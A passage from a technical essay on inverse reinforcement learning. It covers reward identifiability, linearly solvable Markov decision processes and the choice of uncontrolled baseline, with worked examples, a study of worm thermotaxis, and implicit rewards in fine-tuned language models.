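*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* gives the general condition. Suppose we observe two soft-optimal agents with the same reward, or one agent twice, and that the discount factor or the transition probabilities differ between the two cases. The formula for r holds in both. Equating the two versions gives one linear equation for each state and action, in which only the two value functions are unknown. We can recover the reward up to a constant if, whenever two functions w and w′ satisfy

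w(i) − γ Σⱼ T(j|i,a) w(j) = w′(i) − γ′ Σⱼ T′(j|i,a) w′(j) for every i and a,

at least one of them is constant. In other words, apart from constants, no change to the reward may be a shaping term in both settings at once.

In the switch example, any two different discount factors meet this condition. With γ = 0.5, the agent with the shaped reward presses the working switch in A 69 per cent of the time, while the indifferent agent still presses it 50 per cent of the time. Breaking the switch in A also meets the condition. But a second setting that barely differs from the first is of little practical use, even if it meets the condition. The two settings then give nearly the same equations, so small errors in the measured policies cause large errors in the inferred reward.

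A deadline can replace the second setting. Kim and colleagues showed this in 2021 for environments without randomness, and the same paper by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch extends it to random outcomes. On the last step, the agent has no future to consider except a final reward, which the observer must know, so its choices show the differences in immediate reward. The agent with the shaped reward, for example, would press the switch in A 86 per cent of the time even though it works. The observer can then work backwards to find the rest, provided that the reward function is the same at every step.

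The exact conditions are that the agent can reach every state in the same number of steps, and that its possible action sequences produce enough different patterns of visits. Each sequence gives a list of expected discounted visits to the n states, and n of these lists must be linearly independent. In a deterministic environment, it is enough that the agent can stay in its starting state and can reach every other state from there at least one step before the horizon ends. The switch example therefore needs a horizon of only two steps.

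All of these methods assume that the agent's reward stayed the same while something else changed. This is quite a demanding assumption for internal states. A driver presumably wants the same things when a road closes, but the engineer can change her machine's transitions only by altering the machine, which may also change what it values.

### Restricting the reward

If we have only one setting and no deadline, we must restrict the reward itself. The previous section assumed that it depends only on the state when it inferred, for the machine that pushes on 80 per cent of its opportunities, that state B was worth 5.55 more than state A. Such a reward exists only if a single function V satisfies

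τ log [π(a|i)/π(a₀|i)] = γ Σⱼ [T(j|i,a) − T(j|i,a₀)] V(j)

for every state i and action a, where a₀ is some fixed action. With three or more actions there are more equations than unknowns, and many policies have no solution. The three-state machine was a case of this when we let it choose its next state directly. If there is a solution, it is unique up to a constant exactly when no other function of the state has the same expected next value under every action.

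Whether the reward is identifiable is easy to check when actions have deterministic outcomes. We link two states if the agent can choose between them from some state. The reward is identifiable if and only if the links connect all the states. A program that alternates between reading and writing fails this test, however much choice it has about what to read and write. We could add c to the reward of every reading state and subtract c/γ from the reward of every writing state. Each gain would cancel against the loss one step later, so we can never tell from the program's choices which phase it prefers.

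In 2018, Justin Fu and colleagues built the state-only restriction into a learning method that uses one network for the reward and another for the potential. Rawat and Rust describe how Fu's team tested it by disabling two legs of a simulated four-legged ant. An ant trained by an imitation method failed completely, while one that could retrain on the separated reward learned to crawl. Kang warns that, besides a state-only reward, the method's guarantee requires deterministic transitions, fully linked states and training that reaches the exact optimum. If any of these is missing, the ambiguity can return.

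Economists usually let the reward depend on the action, and instead fix the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. If action a₀ always brings 0, the formula for r becomes an equation for V:

V(i) = −τ log π(a₀|i) + γ Σⱼ T(j|i,a₀) V(j).

This is a linear Bellman equation with exactly one solution. Once we have V, the formula gives the rewards of all the other actions. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues in which readers of serial fiction decide after each episode whether to go on. The researchers set the payoff of quitting to zero, which is reasonable for someone who closes an app.

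The choice of restriction can reverse the conclusion. Here are three results for the same machine, which pushes on 80 per cent of its opportunities, with γ = 1/2 and τ = 1:

| Assumption | Extra reward for pushing over waiting | V(B) − V(A) |
|---|---|---|
| The reward depends only on the state | 0 | 5.55 |
| Each action's reward is the log of its probability | 1.39 | 0 |
| Waiting in A brings 0, and so does being in B | 1.92 | −2.15 |

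In the first row, the machine pushes because being in B is rewarded. In the last row, pushing itself is rewarded, and B is worse because there is nothing to push there. All three rows fit the machine's behaviour perfectly.

### Facts and conventions

Kang calls the anchor action a normalisation, not a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call the same assumption "far from innocuous". I think they disagree less than they seem to.

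An anchor rules out no possible policy, so data from one setting can never refute it. It is a harmless convention for any prediction on which all the compatible rewards agree. But if we use the reward to predict what happens when a switch breaks, or read the last column of the table as a fact about the machine, "waiting brings 0" becomes a claim about the machine's actual reward for waiting, and it may be false.

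The zero point and the unit of reward are conventions. Adding a constant to every reward raises all values equally and changes no decision, and doubling both the reward and the temperature leaves behaviour unchanged. The assumption that reward depends only on the state, however, is a claim about the agent, and the agent's behaviour can sometimes refute it.

Van der Laan and colleagues prove that it is enough to fix the average reward in each state under any known reference policy, of which an anchor action is a special case. That average can be measured if someone has recorded actual rewards while following the policy. This is feasible for a shop that knows its customers' payoffs from an earlier trial, but it is hard to see what the corresponding record would be for a network's internal states.

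### When the model of the agent is wrong

So far we have assumed that the agent follows our model, and that we know its discount factor, its temperature and the effects of its actions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines which errors in the model of the agent an inference can tolerate, and Skalse and Abate extended the analysis. They cover perfect optimality, soft optimality, and Ramachandran and Amir's model of an agent that makes mistakes. In all three, the ambiguity does no harm if we use the inferred reward in the environment where we learned it, but the reward is not guaranteed to transfer to a new environment, where an auditor would usually want to use it. Inference with these models tolerates some kinds of error, but even a slightly wrong discount factor or transition function can lead to a very large error in the reward.

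The indifferent agent with the switch shows how this can happen. If an observer thinks the agent's discount factor is 0.89 when it is really 0.9, any reward of the form 0.89E[h(next state)] − h(present state) will fit its behaviour perfectly. Let h(A) = 0 and h(B) = 1,000. For an agent with the true discount factor, these terms don't quite cancel, which leaves a penalty of 0.01 × 1,000, or 10, for every step that ends in B. An agent with that reward would choose B about once in 22,000 steps, although the observer inferred the reward from an agent that chose B half the time.

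This is a worst case. An observer who fixed the reward of staying at 0 would get the right answer here with any discount factor. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that wrong models of human behaviour can cause large errors but the errors shrink as the models improve. Still, the standard models are wrong about people in known ways. For example, they assume that a reward loses the same fraction of its worth with each step of delay, while psychologists find that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future.

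*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results from finite tables to general state and action spaces, which would include vectors of activations. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, it also proves that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded runs, even if the model is wrong. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's warning, because when the model is wrong, the error is measured from the best-fitting reward of the assumed form, which may not be the agent's. The error measure also gives no weight to differences between rewards that predict the same behaviour, so more data will not help tell those rewards apart.

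An observer can also be wrong about what the agent could have done instead. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied this kind of mistake, and Skalse and Abate report that its effects can be catastrophic. The engineer ran this risk when she assumed her machine could move directly to any state.

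## Linearly solvable decision processes

The engineer needs a model that gives her machine some choice over its next state, but not a free choice. *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2006) introduced such a model, usually abbreviated LMDP. The agent sets its own transition probabilities u(j|i), but is penalized for moving them away from a baseline p(j|i), the transition probabilities when it exerts no control.

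### The price of control

At each step the agent pays two costs. One is a state cost q(i), which can be any function of the state. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the chosen probabilities from the baseline:

KL(u‖p) = Σⱼ u(j|i) log [u(j|i)/p(j|i)].

This is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the agent gives any probability to a transition that never happens at baseline. So if the three-state machine never goes directly from state 1 to state 3 at baseline, the agent can't make it do so.

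*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) gives the example of a fair coin that incurs a cost of 1 when it lands heads and nothing when it lands tails. Without control, the average cost is 0.5. Forcing the coin to land tails every time has a KL cost of log 2, or 0.69, which is worse than doing nothing. The best policy reduces the chance of heads to 0.27, which gives an average cost of 0.27 from heads and a KL cost of 0.11, or 0.38 in total.

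We can also think of the control cost as a bribe, as Todorov suggested in 2006. Before each transition, the agent promises to pay log [u(j|i)/p(j|i)] if the next state is j, and collects money if this number is negative. Suppose the three-state machine is in state 2, and its baseline probabilities of going to states 1, 2 and 3 are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, while its observed probabilities are 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9. It pays 0.58 when it moves to state 3, collects 0.12 when it stays, and collects 0.81 when it moves to state 1. The average payment is 0.11, which is the KL divergence.

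According to *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012), the main restriction is that control and noise are interchangeable. The agent can bring about only outcomes that could also happen by chance, and it can make any of those outcomes more likely. This is a fairly natural assumption for a body that moves under forces. In the continuous-time version, where control is a push added to noisy motion, the KL cost becomes the usual quadratic cost of effort. *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* applies the discrete version to animals and treats the KL term as the resistance an animal meets when it departs from the passive dynamics. It is less clear what the KL term would represent for a neural network moving between internal states.

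### The best transition probabilities

Let V(j) be the value of the next state, which here is minus the total cost the agent can expect from there onward. In state i, the agent chooses u to maximise

−q(i) − Σⱼ u(j|i) log [u(j|i)/p(j|i)] + Σⱼ u(j|i) V(j).

Todorov (2014), in *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, solves this by turning the two sums into a single KL divergence. Define the desirability of a state as z(j) = exp(V(j)), so that V(j) = log z(j). The two sums then combine into

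−Σⱼ u(j|i) log [u(j|i) / (p(j|i) z(j))].

This would be a KL divergence if the numbers p(j|i)z(j) summed to 1. Their sum is actually

G(i) = Σⱼ p(j|i) z(j),

so we divide them by G(i) and add log G(i) to compensate. The quantity to maximise becomes

−q(i) + log G(i) − KL(u ‖ pz/G).

The agent's choice affects only the last term, and the best it can do is to make that term zero. It does so by choosing

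u(j|i) = p(j|i) z(j) / G(i).

The agent therefore takes the baseline and tilts it toward desirable states. Nobody has to search through a list of actions to find the best one. What remains is the value of the state, V(i) = −q(i) + log G(i), and taking exponentials gives

z(i) = exp(−q(i)) G(i).

Since G(i) is a weighted sum of desirabilities, this equation is linear in z. The ordinary Bellman equation is nonlinear because it contains a maximum.

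The equation in this form applies to tasks that end, such as reaching a goal. A machine that runs forever has an infinite total cost, so we measure its values relative to its average cost per step, c. This adds c to the right-hand side of the equation for V(i). Writing λ for exp(−c), we get

λz(i) = exp(−q(i)) G(i).

z is an eigenvector and λ is the largest eigenvalue. We can find both by starting with any positive numbers for z and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. For a task that ends, λ is 1. If the agent discounts the future, the equation is no longer linear, but the rule for u still holds with γV in place of V.

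### Inverting the three-state machine

We infer value from behaviour by dividing the observed transition probabilities by the baseline probabilities. The rule for u gives u(j|i)/p(j|i) = z(j)/G(i), where G(i) is the same for every transition out of state i. The ratios for transitions out of i are therefore proportional to z(j), the desirability of the next state.

Suppose the engineer somehow knows that her machine, without control, would have these transition probabilities:

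| Now in | next in 1 | next in 2 | next in 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| State 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| State 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Dividing the observed probabilities in the middle row by the baseline probabilities gives 4/9, 8/9 and 16/9. The desirabilities are therefore in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, and taking logs gives V = 0, 0.69 and 1.39, up to an additive constant. The engineer inferred V(3) = V(2) from the same row when there was no baseline. State 3 now has a higher value than state 2 because, if the machine had done nothing, it would have been twice as likely to stay in state 2 as to move to state 3.

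The state costs follow from the linear equation, which we can rearrange to

q(i) = log [G(i)/z(i)] + c.

With z = 1, 2 and 4, the sums G(i) are 3/2, 9/4 and 3. Dividing by z and taking logs gives 0.41, 0.12 and −0.29. These values do not determine c, because adding a constant to every state cost changes no decision. Setting the lowest state cost to zero gives q = 0.69, 0.41 and 0, and c = 0.29.

On this account, the machine's average penalty per step is 0.21 for the states it is in and 0.08 for control. Without control, it would spend more time in states 1 and 2, and the state penalty would average 0.38. Control therefore reduces the state penalty by 0.17 while adding a penalty of 0.08.

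These numbers assume that the machine optimizes its long-run average cost. If it instead discounts the future by half at each step, the same ratios give γV, so the values are 0, 1.39 and 2.77, and the state costs are 2.08, 1.10 and 0. The order of the states is the same, but the engineer can't tell from the log which set of numbers is right.

### A model that the log can refute

The middle row was enough to find z, so the other two rows can be used to check it. In state 1, the observed probabilities divided by the baseline are 2/3 and 4/3, so state 2 should be twice as desirable as state 1. In state 3 the ratios are again 2/3 and 4/3, so state 3 should be twice as desirable as state 2. Both results match the z found from the middle row.

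Most transition matrices would not produce this agreement. The machine's matrix has seven possible transitions, and each of its three rows must sum to 1, so four probabilities are free. The three desirabilities have an arbitrary scale, so only two of them are free. The model therefore has to fit four measured numbers with two unknowns. If the machine left state 1 half the time instead of two-thirds of the time, the first row would imply that states 1 and 2 are equally desirable, while the second would still imply that state 2 is twice as desirable as state 1, and no state cost could explain both.

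For n states with every transition possible, the matrix has n(n − 1) free probabilities and z has n − 1 free values, so the model places (n − 1)² restrictions on the matrix. For the five clusters that Yu and colleagues found in their language models, that would be 16 restrictions. With finite data, the ratios will never agree exactly, so the engineer would use a standard statistical test to check whether the model fits significantly worse than an unrestricted matrix. A month of readings at one per second gives her about 2.6 million transitions, enough to detect even quite small disagreements.

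She could not tell from a failure what was wrong. The baseline could be mistaken, the cost could depend on more than the state, or the machine might not be optimising anything. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* suggests falling back on the least-squares solution when the reward is supposed to depend only on the state. This gives the value function that, in a certain sense, makes the reward depend as little as possible on the action.

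### Estimating value from visit counts

In practice, dividing one row at a time is a poor way to use noisy data. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, look instead for the values that make all the observed transitions most probable. They call their algorithm OptV. Leaving out a term that does not depend on V, the log-likelihood is

Σⱼ a(j) V(j) − Σᵢ b(i) log Σⱼ p(j|i) exp(V(j)),

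where a(j) is the number of recorded transitions that arrive in state j and b(i) is the number that leave state i. The first part is linear in V, and the second subtracts a convex function, so the whole expression has no local peaks for an algorithm to get stuck on. (Written in terms of z, it can have them.) At the maximum, the expected number of arrivals in each state equals the observed number.

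OptV is fast because it finds V directly and then computes q from the formula above. Unlike the classical algorithms, it never has to solve a decision problem. Dvijotham and Todorov also tried searching for q, which requires solving the problem at every step. With a separate number for each state, this search gave the same answer as OptV but took much longer.

The formula uses only the counts a and b, not which arrival followed which departure. In one long recording, a state's arrivals and departures differ by at most one, so OptV needs only the number of visits to each state. The three-state machine visits its states in the proportion 1 : 6 : 8, which, with the baseline above, is enough to recover V = 0, 0.69 and 1.39.

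The drawback of this economy is that OptV returns a value function even when the model is false. Suppose a second machine makes each move between states half as often as the first, so that it leaves state 1 on a third of its visits instead of two-thirds. It visits the three states in the same proportions as the first machine, so OptV assigns them the same values. But the first row of its transition matrix implies that state 1 is twice as desirable as state 2, the third row implies that state 3 is five times as desirable as state 2, and the middle row implies that state 2 is the most desirable of all. Given the baseline, no single value function fits all three rows, so the model is false of this machine. The engineer should compare the predicted transitions with the recorded ones before she believes the result.

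Dvijotham and Todorov tested OptV on an ordinary decision process, which did not quite fit its assumptions because the agent chose from a fixed list of actions and could not reshape its transition probabilities at will. The agent moved around a grid with obstacles, each move succeeded with probability 0.9, and the cost depended only on the square. OptV used a uniform baseline over the neighbouring squares. Its inferred values closely resembled the true ones, whereas Ng and Russell's method gave quite different values. The policy OptV inferred had a cost 6 per cent above the optimum on the size-9 grid and 0.3 per cent above it on the size-40 grid. Two earlier algorithms, including Abbeel and Ng's, recovered the policy exactly but not the costs.

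This is encouraging, but the test favored OptV in two ways. The true cost depended only on the state, and the algorithms received the exact visit frequencies, as if they had infinite data. Finite data caused more trouble in a second task, where a pendulum had to keep moving at a constant speed. With 12,000 transitions and a separate value for every state, OptV did badly. A version that built the value function from ten smooth bumps, and adjusted their positions and shapes to fit the data, recovered it quite accurately.

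Other evidence that LMDPs can approximate ordinary decision problems comes from Todorov, who converted a problem in which the owner of a machine with 100 levels of wear chooses how much to spend on repairs at each step. The converted problem gave almost the same values as the original, and its policy was 0.9 per cent worse than the best one, compared with 64 per cent for a random policy. But Todorov constructed the baseline from the known effect and cost of every repair, information our engineer doesn't have.

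*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) points out another limit of methods that estimate values. A reward function can be used to predict what an agent would do under new dynamics, but a value function may be of little use unless the dynamics stay similar. Suppose the machine can no longer move from state 2 to state 3, and the baseline probabilities in state 2 become 1/3 for moving to state 1 and 2/3 for staying. Using the old values, we would predict that the machine still leaves state 1 on 67 per cent of its visits. If we instead keep the state costs q and solve the linear equation again, the value of state 2 is only 0.34 higher than that of state 1, because state 2 no longer leads to a better state, and the prediction falls to 58 per cent. The engineer should therefore carry over q rather than the values, provided she trusts the assumptions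 used to infer it.

### Maximum entropy with a uniform baseline

We can now say which decision problem the maximum-entropy method of 2008 solves in reverse. For a task that ends, combining the rule for u with the linear equation gives

u(j|i) = p(j|i) exp(−q(i)) z(j)/z(i).

Multiplying these transition probabilities along a path cancels every z except those at the two ends. The probability of a path is therefore its probability under the baseline, times the exponential of minus its total state cost, divided by the desirability of the starting state. If the baseline is uniform over the possible next states, the probability depends on the exponential of total reward, as in the maximum-entropy model. Dvijotham and Todorov concluded that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is the special case of an LMDP with a uniform baseline. On their grids, the maximum-entropy method gave the same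 result as OptV but took about 20 times as long.

Osa and colleagues trace the 2008 model's trouble with random outcomes to its treating the agent as if the log-probabilities of those outcomes were part of its reward. In an LMDP they are part of the reward, through the penalty on control. The model that made a gamble on a coin toss look attractive was therefore describing an agent that can bias the coin by accepting a penalty. That description is wrong for a gambler, but less obviously wrong for a machine that influences its own next internal state.

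A uniform baseline does not fit the three-state machine, because it leads to the same conflict the engineer found when she let the machine choose its next state freely. Matching only visit counts would not reveal this conflict and would give values of 0, 1.04 and 1.46.

### Where the uniqueness comes from

Dvijotham and Todorov write that in an LMDP the cost and value functions are "uniquely defined given the policy", and they recommend their method to neuroscientists for that reason. The previous section showed that any value function can fit any soft-optimal policy. Both results are correct because they make different assumptions about what the reward can depend on.

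An LMDP agent is also a soft-optimal agent. The KL cost is minus the entropy of u, minus the average of log p(j|i). So the agent behaves exactly like one that chooses its next state directly, has a temperature of 1, and receives a reward of

log p(j|i) − q(i)

for moving from i to j. The baseline fixes how this reward varies among the transitions out of a state, and the only unknown is one number q(i) for each state. The theorem about arbitrary values needs a reward that can vary freely from one transition to another, because it has to cancel whatever differences in V we choose to put in.

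If we allow that freedom here, it has the same effect. Let the state cost q(i) become a transition cost q(i,j). For any function V we like, the cost

q(i,j) = V(j) − V(i) − log [u(j|i)/p(j|i)] + c

reproduces the observed probabilities. We can use it to reverse the values of the three-state machine, so that state 1 is worth 1.39, state 2 is worth 0.69 and state 3 is worth 0. With a suitable constant, a machine in state 2 then pays 2.77 to move to state 1, 1.39 to stay, and nothing to move to state 3. It keeps moving toward its worst state because the moves in that direction are cheap. Its transition matrix is the same as before, and so is its baseline.

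This works only if the cost depends on both the state the machine leaves and the state it enters. If the machine incurs the cost on arrival and the cost depends only on the state it enters, the answer is again unique. The inferred costs are still 0.69, 0.41 and 0, but the values become 0, 0.41 and 0.69, because they no longer include the cost of the present state.

Uniqueness also depends on fixing the weight of the control cost. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* multiplies the KL cost by a constant weight, which converts it into units of reward. This weight acts as the temperature τ, so if it is unknown, the values can only be given as 0, 0.69τ and 1.39τ. If the weight may also differ from state to state, each row of the matrix has its own scale. For the three-state machine, this would remove both of the restrictions that made the model testable,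 and the rows would only have to be consistent about which of two neighbouring states is better.

An LMDP gives a unique value function, up to a constant, if the states are linked in the sense of the previous section, the cost depends only on the state, the price of control is fixed, and the baseline is known. The program that alternates between reading and writing still has no unique answer, because its states aren't linked. The log can provide evidence against the four assumptions taken together, but it can't supply the baseline. If the engineer used the observed probabilities as the baseline, every ratio would be 1, the model would fit perfectly, and all three states would have the same value.

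## The choice of uncontrolled baseline

The engineer inferred that state 3 was the best by assuming how her machine would behave without control. Suppose a colleague with the same log assumes this baseline instead:

| Now in | next in 1 | next in 2 | next in 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 |
| State 2 | 1/25 | 8/25 | 16/25 |
| State 3 | 0 | 1/5 | 4/5 |

Dividing the middle row of the log by the middle row of this table gives 25/9, 25/18 and 25/36, so the desirabilities are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. The other two rows agree with this ratio, so the colleague's model passes the same test as the engineer's. But the values are now 1.39, 0.69 and 0, and state 1 is the best.

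The two accounts differ about how the machine would behave without control. With the engineer's baseline, it would spend 25 per cent of its time in state 3, and control raises this to 53 per cent. With the colleague's, it would spend 75 per cent of its time there, and control lowers this to the same 53 per cent. On the colleague's account, state 3 is a bad state that the machine tends to enter, and control only partly keeps it out.

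### A baseline for every value function

The colleague could have obtained any values she liked. Take any observed chain u and any positive numbers z(j), and define the baseline

p′(j|i) = u(j|i) / [z(j) N(i)], where N(i) = Σₖ u(k|i)/z(k).

N(i) just makes each row sum to 1. To find the best policy for this baseline, we multiply p′(j|i) by z(j), which gives u(j|i)/N(i). These numbers sum to 1/N(i), so dividing by their sum gives u(j|i), the observed chain. The state cost that goes with it is q(i) = c − log [N(i) z(i)], which always exists. (If the machine can get from every state to every other, the linear equation for z has only one positive solution, apart from its scale, so z really is the desirability.)

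The colleague's table comes from z = (4, 2, 1). If all the z are equal, the baseline is u itself, and there are no differences in value to infer.

These are also the only baselines that fit the log exactly. A baseline for the three-state machine has four free numbers, and requiring the three rows to agree removes two, leaving the two differences in value. So the engineer can use her log to rule out most baselines but not to choose among the rest, which all give different values.

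Dvijotham and Todorov's algorithm takes the baseline as given, but they mention that future work might learn it from the data "under some regularizing assumptions". Such assumptions amount to a built-in preference for some baselines over others. Since all the baselines above predict the log equally well, that preference would determine the inferred values.

The engineer doesn't need the whole baseline to rank two states, however. If the machine can reach both j and k from state i, then

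V(j) − V(k) = log [u(j|i)/u(k|i)] − log [p(j|i)/p(k|i)].

Her machine is equally likely to stay in state 2 or move from it to state 3, so the first term is zero. State 3 is better than state 2 if an uncontrolled machine would be more likely to stay, and worse if it would be more likely to move. She can't tell which is true from the log alone, so she needs some other reason to believe one or the other.

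### Worms on a temperature gradient

For a moving body, physics can provide a reason to choose a particular baseline. *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, by Shoichiro Yamaguchi and colleagues, applied an LMDP to the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans*. Worms raised with food at a constant temperature tend to return to that temperature, while worms starved at that temperature tend to avoid it.

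The researchers raised worms at 20°C and put 80 to 150 at a time on a plate that was colder at one end than the other. They used three temperature ranges, centred on 17, 20 and 23°C, and tracked the worms for an hour. A state consisted of the temperature at the worm's position and how fast that temperature was changing. They left out the position because a worm cannot know it.

The researchers assumed as their baseline that a worm exerting no control keeps going in roughly the same direction, so its temperature continues to change at the present rate, with some random noise in both the temperature and its rate of change. They then estimated the value of each state with Dvijotham and Todorov's algorithm, adding a penalty for large differences in value between neighbouring states.

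For fed worms, desirability was highest at 20°C with no change in temperature. Below 20°C, warming was more desirable than cooling, and above 20°C, cooling was more desirable. A ridge of high desirability also ran along zero change at other temperatures, which matches these worms' known habit of crawling along lines of equal temperature. For starved worms, 20°C was less desirable than the temperatures around it, and the rate of change no longer showed which way they were heading, though the ridge remained.

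The researchers also destroyed the temperature-sensing AFD neurons in some worms. These worms moved toward the cold, and the desirability inferred from their behavior rose steadily as temperature fell, whatever the rate of temperature change. Destroying the AWC neurons, which also sense temperature, made little difference.

Yamaguchi and colleagues checked these results in several ways:

- On simulated data with a known value function, the smoothness penalty reduced the error by 88 per cent.
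- A model with both temperature and its rate of change predicted the movements of fed worms better than one with temperature alone.
- Simulated worms that followed the inferred values gathered around 20°C from starting points of 15, 20 and 25°C.
- A strain without ASI neurons, which behaved normally, gave the same pattern of desirability.
- The pattern was stronger in the real data than in 1,000 artificial temperature records, which the researchers had shuffled in a way that kept the typical persistence of temperature over time.

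Most of these checks could not have exposed a wrong baseline. The movements of the simulated worms, for instance, depended on both the baseline and the values, and a different baseline with different values could have produced the same movements. The shuffled records are better evidence. The study's baseline lets the rate of change drift without limit, although a real worm has a top speed, so it would probably make steady temperatures look somewhat desirable for any worm. The shuffled records should share most of this error, and the real pattern still stood out from them.

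The size of the inferred values also depends on how much noise the baseline contains. If the noise follows a bell curve and value rises steadily with slope a, the best policy shifts the average next state by a times the variance of the noise. The inferred slope is the observed shift divided by that variance, so an analyst who assumes noise twice as wide will infer a slope a quarter as steep. The researchers chose the widths that best predicted movements they had not used for fitting. They also note that the method does not require a bell curve.

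The comparison between fed and starved worms depends much less on these choices. If hunger leaves a worm's inertia unchanged, both groups have the same baseline, which cancels when we divide one set of transition probabilities by the other:

V_fed(j) − V_starved(j) = log [u_fed(j|i)/u_starved(j|i)] + a term that depends only on i.

This is evidence that fed worms value 20°C more than starved worms do, relative to other temperatures. It does not show that starved worms dislike 20°C, because they might just like it less.

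### Uniform baselines and divided states

A baseline that treats all possible next states as equally likely depends on what we count as one state. An analyst might choose this baseline when nobody knows what the system would do without control.

With a uniform baseline, dividing a state into k equal parts lowers its value by log k relative to the other states, even though the machine behaves as before. The middle row of the three-state machine has probabilities of 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9, so states 2 and 3 have the same value. The engineer might then open the panel and find that the light for state 3 is really two lights behind one cover, which the machine uses equally often. There would now be four possible next states from state 2, with probabilities of 1/9, 4/9, 2/9 and 2/9. The uniform baseline would give each of them 1/4, so each half of state 3 would be worth 0.69 less than state 2. If she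 had found the two lights behind the cover for state 2 instead, state 3 would have had the highest value.

A baseline that describes what the machine does when uncontrolled doesn't have this problem. The engineer's original baseline gave state 3 a probability of 1/4 from state 2. If the uncontrolled machine uses the two lights equally often, each gets 1/8, and the ratio of observed to baseline probability remains 16/9 for both.

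The entropy bonus, which raises the value of states with many actions, has a similar fault. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (2024) argues that converting a robot's acceleration from metres per second squared to feet per minute squared should not change its best policy. But the conversion multiplies the numbers by 11,811, which adds log 11,811, or 9.4, to the entropy of any random choice of acceleration. A robot that receives this bonus at every step then has an added incentive to delay finishing its task.

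A uniform baseline is sometimes justified. On the grids that Dvijotham and Todorov used, each neighbouring square had one action that led there, and all the actions had the same reliability and cost, so the baseline derived from them was uniform. They warn that a uniform baseline suits physical systems badly, since these often have passive motions that a good controller exploits.

### A pretrained model as the baseline

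A baseline can represent active behaviour as well as inaction. In *On Convex Data-Driven Inverse Optimal Control for Nonlinear, Non-stationary and Stochastic Systems*, Garrabe, Jesawada and colleagues (2023) infer costs from an agent's departures from a reference behaviour, which can be passive motion or a set of demonstrations. In their main example, the agent must balance a one-kilogram pendulum upright, and the reference comes from a controller that can already balance a lighter one. The inferred cost therefore has to account only for how the agent differs from another competent controller.

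Language models come with a natural reference of this kind. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text and then fine-tune it, often with a reward for good responses and a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Let π_ref(y|x) be the probability that the starting model gives response y to prompt x. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, write the objective for the fine-tuned model π as

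Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where β sets the size of the penalty. Dividing this by β gives the LMDP agent's problem again, with π_ref as the baseline and r/β in place of the next state's value. The solution therefore has the same form, with Z(x) as the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

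The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so the ratio of the two models' probabilities determines the differences in reward between responses. The log of this ratio, multiplied by β, is called the implicit reward. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues based a popular training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), on it in 2023. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of answer A from 10 to 30 per cent and leaves answer B at 40 per cent. The implicit reward of A is then higher than that of B by β log 3, or 1.10β, even though the model still gives B more often.

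This baseline has an advantage over the others, because the penalty for departing from it can be part of the actual training procedure. To get a value function from it, let a state be the text so far, so each transition adds one token (a word or part of a word), and suppose the reward comes only at the end of the response. Then β times the log-ratio for a single token equals V(j) − V(i), the change in value from adding that token. Summing these changes gives the value of any unfinished response relative to the prompt.

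The states here are texts, though, not activations. We also learn nothing from the fit, because a text can only follow from the same text without its last token. No two rows of the transition matrix lead to the same state, so we can't cross-check the fit as we could for the three-state machine. For any two models, under mild conditions, some reward would turn the first into the second.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to compare models from different companies. It calculates the reward that would turn Google's Gemma 2 into Meta's Llama 3.2, and uses it to score every token as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" "Freedom" had the highest score, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting symbol. Nobody trained Gemma to become Llama, so this reward describes a difference between the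 two models rather than a goal anyone pursued.

Anything two models have in common cancels out of the ratio. Christian and colleagues found the same contrast between achievement words and relationship words in the pretrained versions of the two families. If an auditor compares a fine-tuned Gemma with its pretrained version, the implicit reward will not show any preference for "Love" that fine-tuning left unchanged.

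### Testing implicit rewards

If the implicit reward captures what a model learned to favour, it should also correctly rank responses that differ from the training examples. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the implicit reward with an explicit reward model, which adds a small layer to turn the network's final activations into a score. Both kinds started from the same language models and trained on the same pairs of better and worse responses.

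In a controlled experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only 2 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so the implicit models were consistently ranking disagreement above agreement. The researchers attribute this to competition between token probabilities. Making one token more likely makes others less likely in the same position, which can include tokens with the same meaning.

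The difference was smaller with realistic data, and it did not always go the same way. These are average accuracies, in per cent, for six models trained on general conversation:

| Test responses | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| General conversation | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |

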